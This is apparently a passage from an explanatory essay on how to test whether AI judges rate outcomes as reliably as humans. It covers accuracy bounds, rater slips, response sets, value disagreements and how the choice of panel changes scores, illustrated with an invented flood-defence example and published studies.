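Xu and colleagues first tried the method on tasks with known answers. Ten people picked the most common colour in each of 100 computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects, and the most common shape in each of another 100. They were right 84% of the time about colours and 54% about shapes. In both tasks, the calculated maximum for humans was above their real accuracy and the calculated minimum for the AI models was below the models' real accuracy, so both limits were correct.

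The crucial assumption also held. Both a weak and a strong AI model were right on every colour image that the human majority got wrong. For shapes that the majority got wrong, the weak model was right 58% of the time and the strong one 89%.

Xu and colleagues then turned to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which five annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator could be at most 87.9% accurate by the plain square root, or 90.4% by the exact version. SemBERT, a model from 2020, matched the panel labels on 91.9% of items. With 10,000 items, they were more than 99.9% confident that it was more accurate than the average annotator, as long as the assumptions hold. On another task, rating the sentiment of sentences on a five-level scale, the best model reached 59% against a human maximum of 66%, which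 doesn't settle whether it was more accurate than the average annotator.

The confidence their formula gives depends heavily on the number of items. If the ten raters in the invented test agreed on 71% of pairs and the AI matched the panel label on 90%, the AI would appear well ahead. But the formula is cautious, and with 200 pairs it would give no confidence in that lead. Reaching 99% confidence would take about 2,000 pairs.

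### When the AI shares the panel's mistakes

More pairs would not help if the AI makes the same mistakes as the panel. Suppose the panel label is right on 180 of the 200 pairs and wrong on 20, and the AI matches it on 170, a score of 85%. Two quite different AIs could have produced that score:

| | Matches where the panel is right | Matches where the panel is wrong | Pairs the AI gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
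| Independent AI | 166 of 180 | 4 of 20 | 166 + 16 = 182 (91%) |
| Imitative AI | 150 of 180 | 20 of 20 | 150 + 0 = 150 (75%) |

The method of Xu and colleagues would put the accuracy of both AIs at 85% or higher. The imitative AI's accuracy is lower than that, but this can't be detected from the observed answers.

The image tests provide little evidence about this danger. Those models learned to detect objects, which a program then counted, and there was no reason to expect miscounts in the same places as people's. A language model learns from what people write, and developers usually then train it on people's ratings of its answers. If people tend to overlook harms that build up slowly, the model may well have learned to overlook them too.

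In medicine, programs have passed the supposed ceiling by imitation. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes programs that sort recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal. On one well-known dataset, their scores beat the usual agreement between specialists, which earlier studies had put at 82–88%. The paper's explanation is that a single team labelled that dataset, so a program could learn the team's habits. Such a program predicts that team's labels very well, but may or may not be better than specialists at reading the recordings.

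The SNLI result deserves similar caution, since the same kind of annotators supplied the labels the models learned from. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that serious flaws in popular benchmarks distort comparisons between language models and people.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels to check the assumptions. The flood pair has no true label, but the bettors could plant some pairs whose answer nobody would dispute. They might describe the same flood and the same repairs twice, and mention in passing that one more person drowned in outcome A. If the panel misses some of these deaths, the bettors can see whether the AI misses the same ones. That would test for shared carelessness, but not for a shared bias about how much a neighbourhood matters compared with a wall.

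A deeper objection on questions of value is that when raters differ only in what they care about, there may be no true label, in which case the 84% would not limit anything. Someone who believes in moral facts can still use the method, but someone who doesn't has no reason to accept its result. The bettors would first have to settle the old dispute over whether moral facts exist.

### People as the baseline

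A more modest use of agreement, which needs no true label, is to show how well a typical human does on the same test as the AI. Some researchers already rely on this comparison when they replace human raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts scored conversations for skills such as conflict resolution and reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. An AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers then used AI raters alone.

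Scoring Ines against a panel label that includes her own vote would give her an unfair advantage over the AI, because she would partly be agreeing with herself. For example, if three people answer A-or-B questions by tossing coins, each matches the majority of the three 75% of the time, while an AI that tosses a coin matches it 50% of the time.

A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage. The organisers score Ines and the AI against the other nine people on the panel, then do the same for each of the other members in turn. On the flood pair, Ines and the AI both chose A, as did two of the other nine, so she and the AI tie. Kay chose B, as did six of the other nine in her comparison. The AI agrees with only three of those nine, so it loses to Kay. Over the whole panel, the AI ties with three people on this pair and loses to seven.

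Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a pass-or-fail test. For each person, they calculate the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the reverse is true. A tie counts towards both. The AI wins against that person if a statistical test shows that its share is convincingly higher, after a correction for running the test once per person. The AI passes if it wins against at least half the people. They recommend at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

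The test covered ten datasets, using six AI models and four ways of prompting them. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This is encouraging for Barnett's side, but choosing the best of so many combinations afterwards overstates the AI's performance, so a bet should name the model and the prompt in advance. The datasets were also ordinary labelling tasks for text and images, so they are a rough guide at best to how well AI would judge outcomes.

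Calderon and colleagues also give the AI an allowance. Before comparing the two shares, they subtract a set amount from the human's because AI labels are cheaper. The sceptic could fairly object that cost is irrelevant to who judges better. But with no allowance, an AI exactly as good as people would nearly always fail, because it would have to be convincingly better to pass. Barnett claimed only that AI would be "about as reliable" as humans, so the bettors could use the allowance to put a number on "about". With an allowance of ten points, for instance, an AI that did at least as well as Ines on 80% of pairs could still win against her if she did at least as well as the AI on 85%, given enough pairs.

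They would also have to agree on how to average, because that choice could easily decide who wins when the gap is small. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), an automated rater of plans for analysing health data agreed with human experts in 82.4% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 82.2%. When every expert counts equally, however many plans each one rated, the AI's figure drops to 80.1%. A fair comparison would average the human figure the same way, and it might drop as well.

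## What if raters disagree without anyone being wrong?

Labelling the flood pair by majority vote means counting the three people who chose A as mistaken. One of them, Pia, may well have been mistaken, if she overlooked that half the families moved away. That would be a slip, meaning an answer she would take back on a second look.

Jon may have answered a different question. The organisers asked which outcome was "better" without saying for whom or over how many years, and he was thinking about the town in fifty years' time. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to work out what the asker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept. Naming a period would remove the ambiguity in Jon's case, but "better" would still be vague.

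Ines may have read everything carefully, understood the question as the others did, and cared more about keeping the water out than about keeping neighbours together. She would give the same answer if asked again. The organisers could write a question that tells her which to put first, but then they would have settled the disagreement over values themselves.

The vote looks the same in all three cases. More careful ratings help with Pia's slip and a better question helps with Jon's misunderstanding, but neither makes Ines agree with the majority.

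### Asking the same person twice

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to isolate, because people who make them sometimes contradict themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses these contradictions to estimate each person's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers.

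Suppose a person departs from their primary label with probability *p* each time. Two answers to an A-or-B question differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate *r* at which people contradict themselves is

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If the ten raters judge all 200 pairs again a month later and change 18% of their answers, the slip rate is 10%. To correct the vote on the flood pair for slips, let *s* be the share of people who really prefer B. The share who say B is then 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), and setting this equal to the observed 70% gives *s* = 75%. Slips made the panel look slightly more divided than it was, but they explain only a small part of the vote for A.

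The same arithmetic applies to disagreements between two people. In the earlier example, Ines and Jon gave different answers on 64 of the 200 pairs. With a 10% slip rate, about 28 of those 64 differences would come from slips and 36 from different settled views.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The dataset happened to include about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments where raters split about 60–40, they contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6%. Correcting for this changes the split to roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

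Gordon and colleagues then imagined a program that always gives the majority's answer. It would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, but it would still disagree with every individual whose primary label differs from the majority's. Scored against individuals, it would be right 99.7% of the time about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 79.5% of the time about how adult a web page is, and 62.6% of the time about the credibility of articles. For toxic comments, they used a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, and the program got 0.73. Neither an AI nor a person could do much better by giving one answer per item.

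The credibility figure is less reliable than those for web pages and toxic comments because the dataset of articles had no repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues instead used a statistical model that predicts each person's answers from those of similar raters, and counted its wrong predictions as slips by the rater. (The figure for word meanings relies on the same model, but it would be 98.7% even with no correction for slips.) This method tends to mistake an unusual but settled opinion for a slip. On the web pages, where they could try both methods, it gave a slip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated ratings. Someone betting on an AI's judgement should therefore insist on repeated ratings, especially if they expect a thoughtful minority to be right.

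Even real repeat ratings can make a rater look more reliable than they are. A rater may remember the flood pair and repeat the earlier answer to stay consistent. One who misreads the description the same way both times will also look consistent. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, which revealed that person's usual answer. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the accuracy based on those usual answers.

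*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports that AI judges also give inconsistent ratings when they judge the same thing again, so the organisers should show the AI each pair more than once too.

### When both answers are reasonable

A rater can change their answer without making a mistake. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact-checker who gives an article two different verdicts may have noticed different parts of it each time, and might accept either verdict. Their method still gives an AI no credit for matching the verdict the fact-checker gives less often.

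The usual test is a forced choice, in which each rater must pick one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead ask for a response set, meaning all the answers the rater finds reasonable. For the flood pair, a rater could tick A, B or both.

Two quite different panels can produce the same seven-to-three vote:

| | Only A reasonable | Both reasonable | Only B reasonable | Forced choice | Accept A | Accept B |
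|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided panel | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7–3 for B | 3 | 7 |
| Relaxed panel | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7–3 for B | 9 | 9 |

On the relaxed panel, six of the eight people who accept both outcomes pick B when they have to pick one, perhaps because its description ends with nobody dying. An AI that chooses A is therefore wrong by majority vote on either panel, but seven people on the divided panel would object to its choice and only one on the relaxed panel would.

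The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how such votes come about. Each rater starts with a settled response set, the answers they would consistently accept on careful reading. Slips can add an answer to this set or drop one, and the result is the set the rater reports. In a forced choice, the rater then picks one answer from that set. In symbols,

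O = F(Eθ)

where θ gives the share of people with each settled response set, E the chances of each slip, F the chances of picking each answer from a given set, and O the votes. On the relaxed panel, with no slips, the share for B is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%. On the divided panel it is simply 70%.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from the votes, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the question offers a separate answer for every possible response set. More raters don't help, since a thousand people like those on either panel would still split about 700 to 300. The organisers can fix the problem by adding a third answer, "both are reasonable", and telling raters to use it whenever it applies. If they already have a forced-choice dataset, having people rate about 100 items both ways is enough for a fair reconstruction, according to the code page for the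 final paper (Guerdan et al., 2025).

Forced choice distorts a comparison when people and AI systems accept the same outcomes but pick differently among them. If most people who accept both A and B pick B, and an AI that also accepts both picks A, the test records a mistake although they agree completely. In simulations, this did more damage than slips in the human ratings when the aim was to choose the best AI judge. Those slips affect all the AIs' scores in a similar way, while the effect of forced choice depends on how each AI picks between outcomes it accepts.

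In the final version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The usual method for choosing an AI judge sometimes picked one that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method picked. The first version reported 34%, based on five models and a single task, deciding whether online comments were toxic.

Both figures are worst cases, and the toxicity result depends heavily on an assumption. The dataset contained only forced choices and combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge. At 30%, the judge it picked agreed with people about whether to allow a comment 55% of the time, compared with 84% for the best judge. Forced choice can mislead, but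 we won't know how badly on any particular test until someone collects response sets.

### Agreeing on the details but not on the verdict

Response sets show whether people reject each other's answers, but not why. Asking about the parts of a judgement separately can show the reason. Ines and Kay may both say that outcome A protects property better and that outcome B keeps more of the community together. If Ines gives property a weight of 3 and community a weight of 2, and Kay does the reverse, Ines will favour A by a point and Kay will favour B by a point. They have noticed the same things, and telling either of them more about the flood wouldn't necessarily bring them closer.

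Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, looked for this pattern in choices between two AI responses to the same request. Seven people said which response was better overall and which had more of certain attributes, such as clarity or detail. On 21 cases that AI judges had disagreed about, two people drawn at random agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on the individual attributes 92.8% of the time. This suggests that the raters mostly saw the same differences between the responses but disagreed about how much each one mattered.

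That is a plausible reading, but the human evidence is thin. The researchers chose the cases and made only 55 attribute comparisons, two or three for each case, including two easy control cases. If they tended to pick attributes on which the responses clearly differed, high agreement is unsurprising. The raters might also have based their verdicts on something they weren't asked about. With seven people and 21 cases, a few unusual raters or requests could change the result considerably.

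The same study has far more data on AI judges. Cao and colleagues had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. They excluded two models whose judgments depended heavily on the order of the responses. When any two of the other 19 preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 models split eight to eleven over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the other more insightful.

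The researchers also selected cases in which two models had each judged the same 20 or more attributes consistently and agreed on all of them. The models still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. With that many attributes, a missing one is less likely to explain the disagreement, though models may weigh attributes differently from people.

But some of the disagreement was about facts. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. High average agreement can therefore hide disputes in which one side is wrong, and a bettor should not assume that every split verdict comes from differing values.

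The weight an AI gives each attribute is also fairly easy to change. Cao and colleagues learned new weights for each of their 17 datasets from that dataset's preferred answers, without changing the models' attribute judgements. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. They varied the number of examples on three datasets, and the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 examples. A developer who obtained a few hundred of a panel's earlier verdicts could therefore tune an AI to that panel's priorities without improving the AI's understanding of outcomes. The bettors should decide beforehand whether to allow this.

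### How the scoring rule changes the bet

Suppose an eleventh person and the AI both take the 200-pair test. On 120 pairs, nearly everyone on the panel agrees that only one answer is reasonable. The person gives that answer on 108 of them and the AI on 114. The other 80 pairs are like the relaxed panel's flood pair: both answers are reasonable, and the panel splits seven to three. The eleventh person has the same habits as the panel and matches its majority on 56 of these pairs. The AI tends to favor the other answer and matches the majority on 24.

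| Scoring rule | Eleventh person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority on all 200 pairs | 164 (82%) | 138 (69%) |
| Give any reasonable answer on all 200 pairs | 188 (94%) | 194 (97%) |
| Match the majority on the 120 near-consensus pairs | 108 (90%) | 114 (95%) |

The AI loses by 13 points under the usual rule and wins under the other two, with exactly the same answers.

Accepting any reasonable answer is fair to the AI, but it makes the 80 relaxed pairs useless as a test, because random guessing would also get full marks on them. The rule also needs a threshold for how many raters must find an answer reasonable. On the divided panel, 30% accept A, so the AI's choice of A is acceptable if the threshold is a quarter of the raters but wrong if it is half. Guerdan and colleagues leave this number to whoever designs the test. In a bet, the threshold determines how much protection a minority's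 values get, so both sides have to agree on it before they see any answers.

Contestants could instead predict the whole distribution of answers, so that nobody has to declare the minority wrong. An AI that predicts 70% of the panel will choose B would get full marks for the flood pair, and one that predicts 90% would lose some. But ten raters are too few to measure the split accurately. If 75% of the population prefers B, the share in a panel of ten will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and in a panel of 100 by about four.

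Matching the distribution also turns the bet into one about predicting opinions. AI models already did this better than nearly all individuals in the study of social norms by Strimling and colleagues, but the sceptic could concede that skill and still doubt the AI's judgement. Gordon and colleagues add the practical objection that a system often has to make a single decision. A town must either build a wall or not, and even a perfect prediction of how raters split doesn't establish which outcome is better.

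*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judgement but gives partial credit for it. It estimates raters' reliability in much the same way as Dawid and Skene, but uses the resulting probabilities instead of rounding them to a single answer. In the earlier calculation, the first round made A 76% likely to be right, so the AI would get 0.76 of a mark for choosing A. Its score would then depend less on one rater dropping out than under majority vote, where a pair that splits five to four can flip from right to wrong. But the method still assumes that each item has a correct level of quality that nobody can see. That assumption suits Pia's slip better than Ines's priorities, where there may be no right answer for the 76% to refer to.

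The simplest way to avoid these problems is to keep only the pairs on which at least nine of the ten raters agree. Slips then matter less, and neither side can complain that a label reflects a bare majority. Barnett could defend this filter on the grounds that his dispute with MIRI was never about dilemmas that divide reasonable people. An AI that can't recognise outcomes nearly everyone finds terrible fails his test, regardless of its answers about river walls.

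Filtering also makes the bet easier for the AI to win. With a pass mark of 90%, the AI in the example would fail by a wide margin when scored on all 200 pairs but pass comfortably when scored on only the 120. More importantly, the filter may remove the unfamiliar and difficult cases on which the sceptic expects the AI to fail. Gordon and colleagues similarly object that such filtering removes the hardest items and hides views that people still hold, both of which the AI will meet in use.

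How much is lost depends on how strict the filter is. Gordon and colleagues cite a dataset in which people judged whether reported events had really happened. More than 70% of the raters agreed on about 77% of the events, but all of them agreed on only 2%. They also describe a study of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but every rater did so for only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would have dropped about three-quarters of the tweets that a majority called hate speech.

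Using only pairs on which all ten panel members agree would also make the comparison with humans unfair to the AI. Each member would match the other nine every time and get a perfect score, so the AI could at best tie. The organisers would have to compare the AI with people whose answers weren't used to choose the pairs, like the eleventh person above.

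## How far does the choice of raters decide the result?

The result depends on which ten people the organisers recruit as raters, even if a filter keeps only the pairs on which nine of them agree. Such a filter can still let through disputes over values. Suppose the flooded town's river residents and hill residents agree on 140 of the 200 pairs and disagree on the other 60. With nine hill residents and one river resident on the panel, all 60 contested pairs would pass the filter.

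Suppose the AI matches the shared verdict on 126 of the 140 uncontested pairs. On the contested pairs, it sides with the hill residents 54 times and with the river residents 6 times. Its score against the majority vote on all 200 pairs depends on which group holds the majority:

- more hill residents on the panel: (126 + 54) / 200 = 90%
- more river residents on the panel: (126 + 6) / 200 = 66%

Replacing one person on a panel of eleven can move the score by 24 points, even if the AI's answers stay the same. If the pass mark is 80%, the choice of the eleventh rater may therefore decide who wins.

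A leave-one-out comparison with people has the same weakness. Suppose every rater always votes with their own group. On a panel of six hill and four river residents, each hill resident matches the majority of the other raters 100% of the time and each river resident 70%, so the AI, at 90%, beats the four river residents. On a panel of four hill and six river residents, the AI scores 66% and loses to all ten, including the hill residents it usually agrees with.

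Scoring the AI against each panel member and averaging the scores reduces the effect, because a small change in the panel no longer reverses the right answer to 60 questions at once. The AI then gets 80.4% on the first panel and 75.6% on the second, so it still does better when the panel has more hill residents.

In general, if a share *c* of the pairs is contested and the AI sides with one group on a share *s* of those, a change of majority moves its score by

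c × |2s − 1|

Here that is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 points. If only 5% of the pairs were contested, it would be 4 points, and the choice of raters would not affect an AI that sided with each group equally often. The effect therefore depends on how often groups take opposite sides in practice, and on whether AI systems side with some groups more often than others.

### How much groups differ

Most datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters across combinations of age and ethnic group, and kept the ratings of 104 after quality checks.

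In one of these conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The difference between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller.

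Homan and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations, with raters in the United States and India. Neither ethnicity nor gender by itself had a clear effect on how often raters called a conversation unsafe, but some combinations of the two did. For example, they estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That estimate is based on few people, since only 24 of the 252 raters were in the Asian category that excluded South Asians.

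The choice of raters can decide a bet even when the groups of raters differ little on average. In the invented test, hill and river residents would each choose outcome A about half the time, because the organisers shuffle the labels, but the two groups disagree on 60 pairs. The bettors therefore need to know on how many pairs the groups' majorities differ.

Differences between groups of raters can be statistically clear but small. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) examined 1,000 ratings of how offensive online comments were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Men gave an average of 1.77 and women 1.58. The differences between age groups were larger. Raters under 30 gave the top score to a comment that called women's studies dumb, while most of those aged 50 and over gave it the lowest.

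The best-known evidence of regional differences is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster, for example. The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so they were not representative of their countries' populations.

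In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to judging AI advice. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, mostly about values or controversial subjects, and to rate the replies. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. With differences that large, the choice of raters could easily decide a bet on which of two models gives better answers.

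But differences in values don't explain all of that movement. People chose their own topics, and the ranking also changed with the topic. Chance matters too. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models came out so close that their order was unreliable. A regional group may rank the models differently partly because its members asked different questions or because it was too small for a stable ranking.

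### Which groups AI systems resemble

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 groups. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. An older model, ada, which had no training on human feedback, scored 0.80 and 0.81. Across the models, training on feedback moved the answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This may be partly because of who gave the feedback. If so, the choice of raters had already influenced the models before anyone chose a panel to judge them.

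Those models are long out of date, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found a similar lean in 23 newer models that anyone can download. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and the researchers compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions were on average 0.047 closer to White raters than to Black raters. For models without that training, the gap was 0.089, equivalent to moving more than a third of the answers by one step on a five-point scale. Every model was closest to college-educated people, but the gap between men and women was below 0.01.

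None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, and a score of this kind can't be converted into the share of contested pairs on which an AI would agree with one group. But it does show that a panel of White graduates would favour these models more than the average panel would. A bettor who recruits from the nearest university might choose such a panel without meaning to.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether an AI could stand in for a group missing from the panel by telling models which group to represent. This instruction tended to move the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. In one example, four women rated a comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. When a large Llama model played a woman, it put 84% of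 its probability on "not offensive at all".

Evidence from opinion surveys is mixed. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had each of six models answer eight questions as 640 invented people. No model got the direction of the difference right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports much better results for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which estimated percentages for groups. They got the direction right for about 79% to 83% of 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, with half credit when a model repeated the national figure.

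The tasks were different enough that both results could be correct. Estimating a group's percentage may be easier than producing hundreds of believable individuals. But even in the better result, the direction of roughly one difference in five was wrong, and the size can be wrong even when the direction is right. An AI that stands in for river residents may also share the contestant's mistakes. The organisers would do better to recruit some actual residents.

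### What experts add

Recruiting experts seems to avoid the question of which public to ask. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises psychological research on when experts deserve trust. Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition is valid where there are regularities and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Shanteau similarly found that experts do best on problems they can break into parts and check against clear standards.

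By those conditions, a flood engineer can be an expert on whether the wall will hold, and a social worker on what happens to families who have to move. Both know things that should affect a verdict on the flood pair, but it is much less clear what feedback would teach either of them how much a neighbourhood is worth compared with dry ground floors. If the engineer gives too little weight to neighbours, no later measurement will show her the mistake.

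When Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas, the order of the cases influenced their verdicts about as much as it influenced other people's, and specialists in ethics did no better. This is a reason not to treat an ethicist's first answer as more reliable than anyone else's, even though moral philosophers practise spotting hidden assumptions and applying principles consistently. Philosophers may still contribute arguments that nobody else on a panel would think of.

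Experts and lay people can also give systematically different answers. In the DICES data, trust and safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority did not, and the reverse happened in 4%. An AI that always matched the expert label would therefore score 66% against the majority's labels.

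The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy, since they also write the guidelines for safety ratings. The two sets of labels alone can't tell us which explanation is right. A bettor who accepts the experts as the standard is therefore relying on their idea of caution as well as their knowledge.

Experts differ among themselves as well. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had a small language model predict the scores that nine experts gave to business proposals. Without any examples, it matched one expert exactly 34% of the time and another only 2% of the time. When experts rated some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged and the rest moved by one point. (These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so the number of repeated ratings may have been tiny.)

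When Lin and colleagues adjusted the model using an expert's background and also added the expert's stated criteria, its accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or they may have made up criteria afterwards that were tidier than the ones they used. The model had only 8 billion parameters, so this is a weak test of what AI can learn from such criteria, but the result is a reason not to assume that a written rule captures an expert's judgement.

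Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells expert-based evaluation, got much better agreement by working on the rating standards first. Senior experts from different political camps helped write standards for judging AI answers about the news. The team revised the unclear ones, and then two experts who had not helped write the standards applied them independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 for which way it leaned, just below the team's own minimum of 0.67.

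This shows that experts can apply a shared rule fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is right. For instance, one rule treats an AI as neutral if it argues for a position because the user asked it to. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the line elsewhere, and that an equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

The method for settling disagreements also matters. A senior expert normally decides, but when experts disagree deeply, a larger group discusses the case and votes if it can't agree. In the invented test, one hill resident and one river resident would agree on all 140 uncontested pairs and split on the other 60. A senior adjudicator would then decide all 60 alone, and the AI would score 90% or 66% depending on where that person lives. A vote would avoid giving one person so much power, but its result would still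 depend on who gets to vote.

### Choosing raters without meaning to

Organisers also choose raters after recruitment, by removing people whose work looks careless. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. These sensible checks removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so an evenly split panel became 55% women. The men may have been less careful, but anyone who had promised both bettors a balanced panel would have had to recruit again.

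Homan and colleagues describe a riskier check, which also flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often. The researchers looked at each person's answers before removing anyone, which reduces the risk of excluding people for their opinions. In the invented test, one river resident among nine hill residents would disagree with each of them on 30% of pairs, while the hill residents would never disagree with one another. An automatic filter would therefore remove the only rater who represents river residents. Repeated pairs, and planted pairs whose answer nobody would dispute, are safer ways to screen raters.

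Pay and language affect who takes part. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and recruited English speakers through an online work platform. Their sample was unusually international but still overrepresented White, Western and educated people. The model that rose seven places in Africa did so among English-speaking online workers, who may have more in common with online workers elsewhere than with their own neighbours.

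The instructions raters get can matter as much as who the raters are, because they affect which opinions raters draw on. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines about what makes a reply good. Aroyo and colleagues asked 16 safety questions and counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of them, even if the other 15 answers were "no". If organisers judged the flood pair the same way, counting an outcome as bad if it causes any serious harm, they would settle much of the argument over values before any rating began.

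The AI's instructions can also affect the result. In Goldfarb and colleagues' study, a Claude-based judge without expert guidance agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at close to the rate expected by chance (kappa 0.03). With the experts' standards built in, kappa rose to 0.79. If the human raters get a guide to what "valuable" means, the AI needs the same guide. Otherwise, the bet will partly measure the effect of having the guide.

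### Ways to choose a fair panel

A random sample stops either bettor from picking friendly raters, but a small one can still favour one side by chance. If 55% of the town lives on the hill and the rest by the river, a random panel of eleven will have a river majority 37% of the time. With 101 raters, that falls to about 16%, and with 1,001 to about one in a thousand. Kirk and colleagues also found that when random groups of participants chose a model for everyone, smaller groups were more likely to choose one that the population liked less.

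The bettors also have to agree on the population. Barnett's "humans" could mean the town, the country or everyone alive. Even a perfect sample of the agreed population lets its larger groups decide every contested pair, so relying on such a sample is a choice about whose values count.

A stratified sample fixes each group's share in advance, so the mix of raters isn't left to chance, but the organisers have to know which groups matter. Age, gender and ethnicity are easy to record, but earlier research cited by Occhipinti and colleagues found that a rater's past ratings or stated values predict their judgements better. Dividing raters by their answers to a few earlier questions about property and community would make more sense. Someone must still decide whether each group gets the same number of raters or a number in proportion to its size.

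A proportionally representative panel doesn't always produce the best average result. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, 100 White participants tended to choose models that the whole population rated slightly higher than those chosen by a representative panel of 100, but non-White people were worse off with the White group's choices. A bettor who cares about the average and one who cares about the worst-off group could therefore disagree about which panel was better.

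The bettors could instead each name half the panel. Neither has to trust the other's idea of a representative sample, so this is the easiest arrangement for both to accept. But each side would pick people likely to favour it, and neither would have a reason to include people both had overlooked. If one side names five hill residents and the other five river residents, all 60 contested pairs end in ties, and the tie-break decides the bet. As with the other rules, the bettors should name the raters before anyone sees the AI's answers.

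Another approach is to count a verdict only if opposed groups both support it. The social network X does something similar with Community Notes, which add context to posts. A note appears publicly only when people whose past ratings usually differ agree that it is helpful. Requiring support from both groups is stricter than requiring nine votes out of ten, because nine hill residents can't outvote the river residents. But it needs enough people from each group to know what that group thinks, and every extra group with a veto can remove more pairs. It also can't catch an error that both groups make.

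Finally, the organisers can report the AI's result with each group separately. This is the most informative option, though it doesn't settle a bet until the bettors choose a rule for combining the results. The same answers from the AI pass or fail depending on that choice:

| Rule | AI's score | Pass mark of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, more hill residents | 180 of 200 (90%) | Pass |
| Majority vote, more river residents | 132 of 200 (66%) | Fail |
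| Five raters from each group, half a mark for a tie | 156 of 200 (78%) | Fail |
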